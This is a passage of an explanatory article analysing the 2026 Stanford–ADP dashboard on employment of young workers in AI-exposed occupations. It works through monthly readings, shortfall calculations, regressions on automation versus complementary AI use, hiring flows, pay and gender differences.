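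The revision also uses a smaller sample of firms with records back to January 2018 to examine trends from before the pandemic. The dashboard's five-year window is too short for that.

Small discrepancies between the dashboard and the study may come from these differences rather than from the labour market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they added part-time and temporary workers, so the restriction to full-time work probably matters less than the treatment of missing codes.

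The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to expand and reweight the dashboard's sample. Reweighting means counting underrepresented kinds of firms or workers more heavily, which could make the figures more representative of the national labour market. It would also make them harder to compare with the 2026 releases, unless the lab recalculates the earlier months the same way.

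## What have the 2026 readings shown, and do they extend the 2025 finding?

The 2026 readings extend the 2025 finding. Employment of early-career workers in highly exposed occupations was down 4.3% from a year earlier in June 2026 and 3.0% in July, while in the least exposed occupations it was flat. The gap has also grown since the first version of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that in June 2026, employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones, compared with 15% in July 2025. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

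### The published readings

The dashboard's charts cover every month, but only a few of the figures have been reported in writing. At the launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab gave annualised rates using data to April 2026. Lichtenberg reported some year-over-year changes for April. Richardson began ADP's monthly summaries with the June data, so there is no written report of the May figures.

| Month | Measure | All ages, high exposure | All ages, least exposed | Ages 22–25, high exposure | Ages 22–25, least exposed | Ages 26–30, high exposure | Ages 26–30, least exposed |
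|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Annualised rate since November 2022 | +1.1% | +2.0% | −3.8% | +2.0% | – | – |
| April 2026 | Year-over-year change | −0.2% | +0.1% | – | – | – | – |
| June 2026 | Year-over-year change | −0.2% | +0.6% | −4.3% | flat | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| July 2026 | Year-over-year change | +0.1% | +1.1% | −3.0% | flat | −2.1% | +1.8% |

A dash marks a figure that appeared only in a chart, if at all.

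The written readings stop in July 2026, with none for August, September or October. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab was still updating the dashboard page on 21 October, but the growth rates in its text were still those published on 22 July. ADP's latest summary is also for July.

The first row gives annualised rates, so comparing −3.8%, −4.3% and −3.0% doesn't show that the decline among young workers sped up and then slowed.

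The wording of the launch figures can also confuse readers. Employment in exposed occupations had grown by an average of 1.1% a year since ChatGPT appeared, but Richardson wrote that annual employment growth "has increased by 1.1 percent", which could be read as saying that growth sped up. An annualised rate of 1.1% compounds to about 4% over 41 months, but employment fell by 0.2% in the year to April 2026, so all of the growth came before April 2025. The least exposed occupations also slowed, growing by about 7% in total but only 0.1% in the final year, so the slowdown up to April was general. The least exposed occupations began to grow again only in June and July, while growth in the highly exposed ones stayed close to zero.

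### Does "high exposure" mean one quintile or two?

Richardson's monthly summaries compare "high exposure" jobs with the "least-exposed" jobs without defining either group. The definition matters because the August 2026 revision combines the two most exposed quintiles, while the launch note reports on the single most exposed quintile.

ADP most likely uses "highly AI-exposed occupations" to mean only the fifth, most exposed quintile. Richardson used the phrase at the launch to describe the decline of 3.8% a year, which compounds to about 12%. The AI researcher Randal Olson plotted the dashboard's April data in *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (2026) and found the same 12% decline for that quintile alone.

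The figures on the dashboard page are consistent with ADP's June reading. On 22 July, the Stanford lab reported that employment in the fifth quintile had fallen over the past year by 5.4% among early-career women and 3.1% among early-career men. The change for both together must lie between those numbers, as ADP's −4.3% does. In the first quintile, employment fell by 3.6% among women and rose by 1.1% among men, which is compatible with ADP's "flat" if men hold most of those jobs. This check isn't conclusive, because the figure for the top two quintiles combined might fall in the same range, but nothing suggests that ADP changed its definition after the launch.

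### What does the smaller fall in July mean?

Between the June and July readings, the year-over-year fall among exposed early-career workers shrank from 4.3% to 3.0%. It would be natural to assume that employers hired more young people in July 2026. They may have, but the two readings don't establish it, because each depends on two months. Dividing one by the other gives:

(1 − 0.030) ÷ (1 − 0.043) = 0.970 ÷ 0.957 ≈ 1.014

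This means the change in employment from June to July was about 1.4% more favourable in 2026 than in 2025. The difference could come from a good July in 2026 or a bad July in 2025. The table shows two invented histories of the employment index that produce the same pair of readings.

| | June 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | June reading | July reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rises in July 2026 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.888 | −4.3% | −3.0% |
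| Employment fell in July 2025 | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.876 | 0.876 | −4.3% | −3.0% |

In the second history, nothing improved in 2026. July was compared with a weaker month, which economists call a base effect. Readers can tell the two cases apart using the dashboard's charts, which plot the index itself.

A change in the sample may also have contributed to the improvement from June to July, because the Stanford lab selects a slightly different set of firms for each release. Most of the other groups improved too. Among workers aged 26 to 30, for example, the reading rose by 0.5 percentage points in highly exposed jobs and by 0.9 points in the least exposed ones. Part of the July improvement may therefore be unrelated to AI exposure, although exposed early-career workers had the largest gain of any group.

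Finally, the 1.4% shift in one month could be an ordinary fluctuation. Brynjolfsson considers the monthly changes noisy. The shift is more than four times the average monthly decline in this group's employment, which Lichtenberg puts at about 0.3%. Neither of Richardson's summaries gives a margin of error, so it would take several more readings to tell whether the decline has slowed.

Employment had not recovered by July 2026. It was 3% lower than in July 2025, when it was already lower than a year earlier.

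### How much do 34 negative months add?

Richardson described July as the 34th straight month of contraction for early-career workers in highly exposed jobs, a trend that began in October 2023. The count is based on year-over-year changes, so it does not mean that employment fell from each month to the next.

Suppose a group's employment index has been 1.00 for years, drops to 0.95 in a single month, and then stays there. The year-over-year change will be −5% for twelve months, starting with the month of the drop, because each of those months is compared with one before the drop. A 34-month run of "contraction" could therefore include as few as three months in which employment fell, and employment could have risen slightly in many of the others.

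Neighbouring readings are similar because each one combines twelve monthly changes and shares eleven of them with the reading before. The 34 readings are therefore much weaker evidence than 34 independent measurements would be.

The run of readings is more useful when we compare years that don't overlap. Employment was lower in July 2024 than a year earlier, and it was lower again in July 2025 and in July 2026. A single round of job cuts followed by a recovery could not have produced three annual declines in a row.

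The first version of the study already covered the period of the first 22 readings in the run, from October 2023 to July 2025. Only the last twelve readings are new, and they add one more year of decline. The extra year is still useful because some critics expected the pattern to be temporary.

Lichtenberg reports a rate of decline of 2.8% up to April 2024 and more than 4% a year since. If the first number is also an annual rate, both are consistent with the launch figures. The index would fall to 0.961 after 17 months at 2.8% a year, and would then have to fall about 4.5% a year for two years to reach its April 2026 level of 0.876. The June reading of −4.3% is close to that rate, and the July reading shows a slower decline.

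### Are slightly older workers now affected?

The 2025 study found no statistically significant decline among workers over 25. But in the 2026 readings, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 in highly exposed jobs fell by 2.6% in the year to June and by 2.1% in the year to July, while it grew in the least exposed jobs.

In July, the difference between the two groups of occupations was larger at ages 26 to 30 (3.9 percentage points) than at ages 22 to 25 (3.0 points). In June, it was 3.5 points at ages 26 to 30 and 4.3 points at ages 22 to 25. One month of data is too little to conclude that the divergence is now worse for the older workers, particularly given the doubts about the July reading.

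The decline at ages 26 to 30 seems to have started later. Olson's chart of the April data shows this group's employment in the most exposed occupations at roughly its November 2022 level. If it was falling by more than 2% a year by June, it must have risen first. Workers aged 31 to 34 may have followed a similar path. Lichtenberg reports that their employment fell by 1.7% in the year to April, apparently in exposed occupations, although Olson shows it still above its November 2022 level. Employment of those aged 35 to 40 was growing by 2%. The Stanford lab calls the evidence of a divergence up to age 34 "muted".

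A decline that moves up the age range has at least two possible explanations. Employers may have begun to need fewer people with a few years of experience, or the workers affected by the original decline may have grown older. People who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 were 25 to 29 by July 2026. If companies hired fewer of them into exposed jobs in 2023 and 2024, fewer people aged 26 to 30 would now hold those jobs, even if employers' demand for that age group had not changed. The headline readings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

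### What is the kept-pace shortfall?

The monthly readings show that employment kept falling, but not how large the gap between more and less exposed occupations has become since 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured that gap in their August 2026 revision. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations combined and grew by about 10% in the other three combined.

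The kept-pace shortfall compares the actual employment of exposed young workers with what it would have been if it had grown like that of less exposed young workers:

Shortfall = 1 − (exposed index ÷ less-exposed index)

= 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

For every 1,000 exposed young workers in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026. If their number had grown at the same rate as the other group's, there would have been 1,100. The difference of 210 workers is 19% of 1,100 and 21% of the original 1,000. The second figure is the divergence of 21 percentage points also mentioned in the study.

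The 19% shortfall includes both lost jobs and missed growth, so employment fell by less than 19%. Of the 210 missing workers, 110 reflect a reduction in headcount. The other 100 are workers these occupations would have added if they had grown at the same rate as less exposed ones.

The calculation uses less exposed young workers to estimate what would otherwise have happened, and this comparison may be imperfect. If a graduate can't find work as an accountant and becomes a security guard instead, the gap widens by two workers, because the exposed group has one fewer and the less exposed group has one more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure quintiles, but that doesn't rule this out, because a graduate whose first job is as a security guard doesn't count as switching.

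### Is the dividing line arbitrary?

One regression suggests that the authors chose a sensible place to draw the line between exposed and less exposed occupations. They calculated the percentage change in each occupation's early-career employment from November 2022 to June 2026. They then estimated how the average change in each exposure quintile differed from that in the first, giving larger occupations more weight. The table shows the results for firms with payroll records back to 2018, before any adjustment for education or other differences between occupations.

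| Exposure quintile | Difference from first quintile, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Second | +3.9 | 4.0 |
| Third | −1.3 | 4.2 |
| Fourth | −14.5 | 4.1 |
| Fifth | −17.9 | 3.6 |

The standard error measures each estimate's uncertainty, and as a rule of thumb, an estimate less than two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance. By that test, the second and third quintiles did not differ from the first, while the fourth and fifth did much worse. The decline begins abruptly between the third and fourth quintiles, where the authors divided their two groups.

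Comparing only the first and fifth quintiles gives a gap of similar size. In the dashboard's April data, the fifth quintile's shortfall relative to the first was about 18%.

The same regression showed nothing comparable among workers aged 35 and over. Estimates for these workers in the fifth quintile ranged from −0.9 to +3.1 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. The results for ages 26 to 30 were ambiguous. The estimate was −4.8 points (standard error 3.3) in the firms with records since 2018. In the larger set of firms with records since 2021, it was −7.4 points (standard error 2.8), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

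### Did the shortfall really rise from 15% to 19%?

The increase from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 is the most direct evidence that the finding has persisted and grown, but part of it might come from a change in method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the 15% figure for "the July 2025 data vintage", which could mean the data as they stood in 2025, when the team did not yet fill in missing occupation codes. They describe their main findings as largely insensitive to this step, but the measured decline in the fifth quintile was 12% with the codes filled in and 8% without.

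The dashboard's readings allow a rough test because each one compares two months within the same release. A 15% shortfall puts the exposed group at 0.85 of the level it would have reached had it kept pace with the other group. If it then falls 4.3% in a year while the other group stays flat, as in the June reading, it ends at 0.85 × 0.957 ≈ 0.81, a shortfall of 19%. The July reading gives 0.85 × 0.970 ≈ 0.82, a shortfall of 18%.

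The match is approximate because the readings use only the first and fifth quintiles, while the shortfall uses all five. But it suggests that most of the increase reflects a real change in employment at these firms rather than the new method.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The study's successive versions had headline numbers of 13%, 16% and then 19%. The third number measures something different from the first two, so the sequence is not evidence of steady growth.

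| Published figure | Data through | Occupations compared | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | July 2025 | Fifth quintile with first | Regression within firms |
| 16% | September 2025 | Fifth quintile with first | Regression within firms |
| 15% | July 2025 | Top two quintiles with other three | Ratio of employment indexes |
| 19% | June 2026 | Top two quintiles with other three | Ratio of employment indexes |

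For July 2025, the regression gave 13% and the simpler ratio gave 15%. Two of the six points between 13% and 19% therefore come from switching measures. The like-for-like comparisons are 13% with 16% for the regression and 15% with 19% for the ratio.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simpler measure because it "requires no modeling choices". It is easier to check, since anyone with two index values can reproduce it. But the researchers still had to choose which firms to include, where to divide the quintiles and how to treat missing occupation codes.

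There was a second reason to stop emphasising the regression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in their August summary that, after they improved the data, the within-firm estimates still pointed in the same direction but were more sensitive to how they were calculated.

The new headline number is more useful than the regression for following the gap over time, but less useful for explaining it, because it does not remove shocks to whole firms. The study now documents a larger gap than it did in 2025, but is less able to rule out that troubled firms account for some of it.

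### Is the gap growing by half a percentage point a month?

Lichtenberg wrote in June 2026 that the effect had grown by "roughly half a percentage point per month, consistently, month after month". The shortfall rose by four points in the eleven months from July 2025 to June 2026, or 0.36 points a month. At half a point a month, it would have risen by 5.5 points and passed 20%.

Rounding can't account for the difference. The published 15% and 19% could each be off by up to half a point, so the true increase over the eleven months was between three and five points, or at most about 0.45 points a month.

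Half a point closely matches a different quantity, the average monthly growth of the gap since ChatGPT came out. The launch rates for early-career workers, −3.8% and +2.0%, differ by 5.8 points a year, or 0.48 points a month. The 21-point divergence in the August revision, spread over 43 months, averages 0.49 points a month. Lichtenberg doesn't explain the calculation, but it may have been similar.

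An average like this also can't show whether growth was steady. Employment could have fallen sharply in some months and risen in others, and the same article says the monthly trend is noisy.

The gap does not seem to be growing faster than before. The shortfall grew by an average of 0.47 points a month over the 32 months to July 2025, when it reached 15%, and by 0.36 points a month over the next eleven months. Even with the rounding most favourable to acceleration, the two rates are about equal. The evidence supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' statement that the divergence has "widened steadily".

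### No visible job loss in the economy as a whole

The dashboard shows much less disruption in total employment than among young workers. In the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed quintile. Employment grew in every age group over 25, with the largest increase, 11%, among workers aged 35 to 40. The researchers conclude that there is no evidence of widespread, economy-wide job displacement from AI.

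Surviving firms probably grew faster than the country as a whole, but the difference between 6% and 4% is small compared with the gap among young workers.

Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2%. The two most exposed quintiles had 57% of these workers in November 2022, so an 11% fall there took about 6 percentage points off the age group's total. Employment in the other three quintiles grew by 10%, which added back about 4 points.

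That offset may be weakening. Early-career employment in the least exposed occupations grew by an average of 2% a year up to April 2026, but was flat in both the year to June and the year to July. Richardson reports that employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 1.3% in the year to July. If the dashboard's sample and the study's are comparable, much of the age group's total decline since 2022 happened in that year.

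Early-career workers were 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and the 57% of them in exposed occupations made up 4.2% of the sample. If 21 workers are missing for every 100 in this exposed group, the shortfall is roughly 0.9% of the sample's original employment, or some 40,000 people out of 4.6 million. Had exposed young workers kept pace, total employment would have grown by about 7% instead of 6%.

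The all-ages readings are also easy to overinterpret. ADP wrote that employment in AI-exposed occupations had "contracted" in the title of its June summary and that it "rose slightly" in the July title. The year-over-year changes were −0.2% and +0.1%, so employment in both months was practically the same as a year earlier.

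## Where is the decline concentrated, and how does it happen?

The decline is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. It happens mainly because employers hire fewer young workers, not because more of them leave. Base pay has changed little. Most of the evidence comes from the August 2026 revision, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined what accounts for the 19% shortfall.

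### Four occupations by age

The dashboard plots four occupations by age, two with high AI exposure and two with lower exposure. The table combines the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's description of the charts in October 2026 with percentages from 2025 data.

| Occupation | Exposure quintile | Ages 22–25 | Older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Fifth | Large decline (20% from late 2022 to September 2025) | Modest declines in the next-youngest groups, growth in the rest |
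| Customer service representatives | Fifth | Noticeable decline (nearly 11% by July 2025) | Decline at ages 26–30, growth above that |
| Stock clerks | Second | Similar to other ages | Similar to the young |
| Home health aides | First and second | Larger gains than at other ages | Smaller gains |

The figure for developers comes from the slides that Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented in January 2026.

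Each row compares workers of different ages in the same occupation. Employment of 45-year-old developers grew, though it should have fallen if companies simply needed fewer developers. Whatever is reducing employment in these two occupations mainly affects people near the start of their careers.

The decline may now be affecting workers slightly further into their careers. In August 2025, ADP Research reported that employment of workers aged 26 to 30 was mostly flat in both exposed occupations. By October 2026, it had declined in both. This fits the dashboard's 2026 readings for the same age group. Those readings could reflect either weaker demand or the workers first affected moving into this age group.

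Home health aides are a useful check that young workers aren't losing ground everywhere, but a poor guide to what would have happened to young developers without AI. Demand for home care depends on things like the number of frail elderly people, which has little to do with demand for software.

### How widespread is the decline?

Four occupations out of more than 730 may not be representative, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also counted how many occupations gained early-career workers between November 2022 and June 2026. About 60% of occupations in the least exposed quintile gained them, compared with about 30% in the most exposed. The decline therefore extends well beyond developers and call centres, but not to every highly exposed occupation.

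Computer occupations alone don't account for the result either. Without them, the fifth quintile's decline relative to the first was 19.0 percentage points instead of 19.3.

The gap appears in every census region, but its size varies. The table shows the change in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in each region. The last column is the difference between the other two, so it is approximate.

| Region | Most exposed quintile | Gap with least exposed quintile | Implied change in least exposed quintile |
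|---|---|---|---|
| West | −21% | −26 points | +5% |
| Northeast | −13% | −26 points | +13% |
| Midwest | −9% | −14 points | +5% |
| South | −7% | −16 points | +9% |

The West and the Northeast have the same gap, but most of the West's gap comes from a steep fall in exposed jobs, while half of the Northeast's comes from growth in the least exposed ones.

The Canaries Dashboard also groups states by how much their residents use the AI model Claude relative to the labour force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in those with the lightest use. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible. But states with heavy use probably also have more technology companies and professional firms, which could have cut back for other reasons.

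### How the Anthropic Economic Index sorts AI use

The exposure score measures what AI could do, but not whether people use it to replace work or to help with it. The researchers measure that with the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on several million conversations with Claude. The index matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the government database behind the exposure scores, and adds up the tasks in each occupation.

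Claude itself classifies the conversations, using five patterns that Anthropic's researchers defined:

| Pattern | What the user does | Type of use |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as formatting a document, with little further exchange | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Tries out the result and reports errors until it works | Automation |
| Task iteration | Develops and refines a piece of work together with Claude | Complementary |
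| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Complementary |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check work the user has already done | Complementary |

Anthropic also told Claude to choose "none of the above" liberally, so the automation and complementary shares don't have to add up to 100%. If 1,000 conversations relate to an occupation's tasks, and Claude classifies 500 as automation, 350 as complementary and 150 as neither, its automation share is 50% and its complementary share is 35%.

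The line between automating and complementary uses of Claude is debatable in some cases. Asking it to check a finished database query counts as complementary, but repeatedly pasting in error messages counts as automating, even though the programmer and Claude are plainly working on the problem together.

Accountants are among the occupations with the highest automation shares, and receptionists were too in the first release of the index, from March 2025. Chief executives rank near the top for complementary use, as registered nurses and maintenance workers did in the March 2025 release. A maintenance worker can ask Claude how a boiler valve works, but Claude can't replace the valve. A high complementary share can therefore mean that AI makes workers more valuable, or just that it can't do the main part of their job.

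### Automation use and employment

On the dashboard, early-career employment falls or grows more slowly in occupations where a higher share of AI use automates work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no such pattern for AI use that complements workers.

A weakness of these charts is that they may reflect how much people use AI rather than automation specifically, since the two tend to rise together. In the March 2025 data, the average occupation in the lowest automation group accounted for 0.05% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.73% for the average occupation in the highest group.

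To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues included all three measures in one regression for each age group, giving more weight to larger occupations:

Change in employment = a + b₁ × automation + b₂ × complementary use + b₃ × overall use

The Canaries Dashboard measures employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026. It expresses each measure of AI use in standard deviations, a unit based on how much occupations typically differ. The coefficient b₁ is the difference in employment growth associated with one standard deviation more automation, among occupations with the same complementary and overall use.

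For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation use (b₁ = −0.098). Neither the coefficient for complementary use (0.016) nor the one for overall use (−0.029) was statistically significant.

The table gives the results in percentage points for two versions of the index. The first uses the March 2025 release, which covers only use of Claude's consumer apps. The second pools three releases from September 2025 to April 2026 and adds use through the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

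| Age | Automation, March 2025 | Complementary, March 2025 | Automation, later releases | Complementary, later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −8.4* | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | −4.1* | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.8* | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.4* |

The association with automation is strongest for the youngest workers and almost disappears by age 50. For workers aged 41 to 49, complementary use is associated with a gain of 2.4 percentage points in both versions. The authors call this age pattern their "most direct evidence on mechanism".

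The automation result for young workers is more certain than the gain for workers in their forties. Its standard error is 1.8 points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 6 to 13 points. The gain for workers in their forties could be very small, since its range in the first version is about 0.4 to 4.4 points. The gain also appears in the later version, but this is only limited confirmation because both versions use the same employment data and differ only in how they measure AI use.

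Complementary use has no statistically significant effect on young workers, but the effect may not be zero. In the first version, the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of nearly 6. The safest conclusion is that complementary use isn't associated with a decline nearly as large as the one associated with automation.

### The limits of one company's chatbot logs

Claude is one of several widely used AI systems, and its users may not work the way ChatGPT or Gemini users do. If programmers prefer Claude and office clerks prefer something else, the index will describe programming well and clerical work badly.

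A more basic problem is that the index matches conversations to tasks, not to users' jobs. Someone who asks for help with a balance sheet could be an accountant, a student or a bakery owner. All three add to the measured use of AI in accounting, but only the accountant's conversation is direct evidence of how accountants work.

The shares can also be based on very few conversations. In the two groups with the lowest complementary shares, the average occupation accounted for only 0.01% and 0.09% of Claude conversations, and Claude classified many of those as "none of the above". This is less of a concern because Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results after dropping occupations with little use.

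Timing is harder to deal with, because the earliest logs date from around the start of 2025, when the decline among young workers was already under way. A firm that has stopped hiring juniors for other reasons may give their old tasks to a chatbot, and the result would look the same as if the chatbot had come first. The regression also doesn't control for other characteristics that occupations with high automation shares have in common, such as the office work done by both accountants and receptionists.

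### Fewer hires or more departures?

The number of young workers in an occupation can fall because fewer join or because more leave. The dashboard's employment index doesn't show which, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted entries and exits separately for the revision.

They count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent from it the month before, and a separation when the reverse happens. They add up each flow over twelve months and divide it by the group's headcount at the start of that period. The change in headcount is then:

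Hires − separations + net movement across age limits + net movement between exposure quintiles

The last two terms changed little over the period, according to the authors, which leaves hires and separations to explain the gap.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, for every age group and at every level of exposure. Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" labour market, in which people stay in their jobs and few new ones open up. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile of occupations as in the least exposed. The employment gap between the two opened because hiring fell further in the most exposed quintile.

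A hypothetical example shows how a group can shrink even when fewer people leave. Each column starts with 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 and covers one year. The ageing row is the number who turn 26 minus the number who turn 22 while employed.

| | Before the slowdown | Less exposed, after | More exposed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 450 | 380 | 330 |
| Separations | 350 | 280 | 280 |
| Net loss through ageing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
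| Change in headcount | 0 | 0 | −50 |

Separations fall by 70 in both groups. In the less exposed group, hiring falls by the same amount and the headcount holds steady. In the more exposed group, hiring falls by 120 and the headcount drops 5%.

The Canaries Dashboard points out that the two flows also affect each other. When fewer people quit, an employer has fewer vacancies to fill, so some of the fall in hiring results from lower turnover. But that can't by itself explain why the exposed group shrank. If firms had hired less only because fewer people left, headcount would have held steady, as it does in the less exposed group of the example.

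Another objection is that a hiring freeze that hit every occupation equally would still reduce employment among 22- to 25-year-olds more in AI-exposed occupations. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, while many warehouse workers and cleaners start at 18 and are already employed by 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree. They also find one among workers aged 18 to 21, an age group in which exposed and less exposed occupations depend on new hiring to a more similar extent, though the sample for that group is smaller and more volatile.

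The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites an outside study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that gives some support to the hiring explanation. Using résumés and job postings, they found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, and that tasks exposed to generative AI were disappearing from ads for junior jobs.

### Is this displacement?

The decline among young workers is better described as fewer of them being hired than as "displacement", which usually means people losing jobs they already have. The payroll data show no sign that such losses explain the decline.

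This makes some of the earlier language about the dashboard misleading. In its 2025 article, ADP Research described AI as doing tasks such as answering calls and "thereby displacing the worker". "Displacing" is still accurate if it refers to tasks, since a company can give a chatbot the work it would have given a new recruit. But then nobody is dismissed, and the person affected may be a student who never learns that the job would have existed.

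AI could have caused some layoffs even if this finding is correct. A separation in the data can be a resignation, a dismissal or the end of a contract, so total separations would fall if resignations fell by more than dismissals rose. The sample also leaves out firms that closed, where everyone lost their job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study by Hyman and colleagues of unemployment insurance claims in California, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs.

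Payroll records also can't show what happens to people firms don't hire. They might be unemployed, studying for another degree, or working at a company outside the sample. The effect on them could range from a few months' delay to a different career.

### Why hasn't pay fallen?

The August revision again finds little difference in base salary trends between age groups or exposure quintiles, although pay might be expected to fall along with employment if employers want fewer young workers in exposed jobs.

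Averages can hide a fall in pay when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm has five new recruits earning $60,000 each and five workers with three years' experience earning $80,000 each, for an average of $70,000. If the firm later has only one new recruit and five experienced workers, the average rises to about $76,700, although nobody has had a raise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at pay for people who stayed with the same employer and for new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, for both young and older workers. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship to AI exposure. For older new hires, it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. They consider all of these differences small compared with the gap in employment.

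Young software developers are a partial exception. Their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT appeared, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. The averaging problem could explain this too, if companies mainly stopped recruiting lower-paid engineers.

The authors still think slow-moving wages may be part of the explanation. They also discuss a theory by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that a technology's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. Pay falls if it takes over the difficult tasks, because more people can then do the job. AI does some of each, so the effects could cancel out.

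As in 2025, the main limitation is that base salary leaves out variable pay such as bonuses, commissions and company shares, which is largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI. If a developer with a salary of $120,000 and $40,000 a year in shares has the shares cut by half, total pay falls by 12.5% but base salary doesn't change. The result is therefore weak evidence about total pay in occupations where variable pay is large.

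*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests that young people have lost income in a way the ADP figures would miss. It reports that new graduates with the most AI-exposed college majors saw their initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and their initial earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This is consistent with the ADP result, because pay can hold steady within an occupation while people who can't get into it earn less. For example, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the average earnings of computer science graduates but doesn't affect the average salary of developers.

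### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that young workers are affected more than their older colleagues because the two groups know different things.

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people have written down and can teach in a classroom, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing which customer complaints are about to become serious or which part of an old program is risky to change. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at reproducing codified knowledge. New graduates offer mostly codified knowledge, and employers have traditionally given them routine work that is easy to check. AI would then compete with beginners and make experienced workers more productive.

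To test the idea, the authors had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rate 7,514 ADP job titles from 1 to 10 on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. They gave the model mathematics, law and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and mechanical repair, negotiation and managing people as examples of tacit knowledge. They then averaged the ratings for each occupation and split occupations into high and low on each scale.

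Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores. Both results are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

The first result, about young workers, is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree. The second result, about experienced workers, still holds with that control. This is a difficulty for the theory, which is meant to explain the decline among young workers.

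The test may also be too strict. Codified knowledge here means the kind that formal education teaches, so an occupation's codified score and its share of graduates measure much the same thing. Removing the effect of one also removes much of the effect of the other. The data can't show whether young workers are struggling because AI has learned what universities teach or because something else has gone wrong in the job market for graduates.

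Customer service is another difficult case for the theory. The examples given to the model label customer service knowledge and complaint handling as tacit, yet young customer service representatives show one of the clearest declines in employment. The theory can explain this if beginners mostly answer standard questions from a script and leave hard calls to experienced colleagues. Growth in the employment of older representatives fits that explanation, but testing it requires data on who does which tasks, which payroll records don't contain.

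In their August summary, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the distinction "appears important". The study itself describes the estimates as purely suggestive, which is a fairer account of the evidence.

### Young women and young men

In July 2026 the dashboard added a breakdown by gender. Early-career women are more likely than men of the same age to work in exposed occupations, and their employment has grown more slowly at every level of exposure. The table shows the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures for workers aged 22 to 25.

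| | Women | Men | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share working in the most exposed quintile | 43.8% | 32.4% | 11.4 |
| Share working in the second most exposed quintile | 21.2% | 18.1% | 3.1 |
| Annualised rate since November 2022, most exposed | −4.5% | −2.5% | −2.0 |
| Annualised rate since November 2022, least exposed | +1.3% | +2.7% | −1.4 |
| Year-over-year change, most exposed | −5.4% | −3.1% | −2.3 |
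| Year-over-year change, least exposed | −3.6% | +1.1% | −4.7 |

Since 2022, the gap between women's and men's employment growth has been only slightly larger in exposed occupations. It should be much larger there if AI were the main reason for women's slower growth. Over the latest year, the gap was twice as large in the least exposed quintile, where AI should matter least. The lab concludes that AI-related differences between women and men come mostly from the kinds of occupation they work in.

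It is easy to turn this into a stronger claim. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, wrote that most of the gap in employment growth traces back to the mix of occupations. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that the second most exposed quintile has behaved like the most exposed one, and the other three like the least exposed. This puts 65% of women and 50.5% of men in exposed jobs, and gives these annual growth rates:

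Women: 0.65 × (−4.5%) + 0.35 × 1.3% ≈ −2.5%

Men: 0.505 × (−2.5%) + 0.495 × 2.7% ≈ +0.1%

Women, if they had the men's mix of jobs: 0.505 × (−4.5%) + 0.495 × 1.3% ≈ −1.6%

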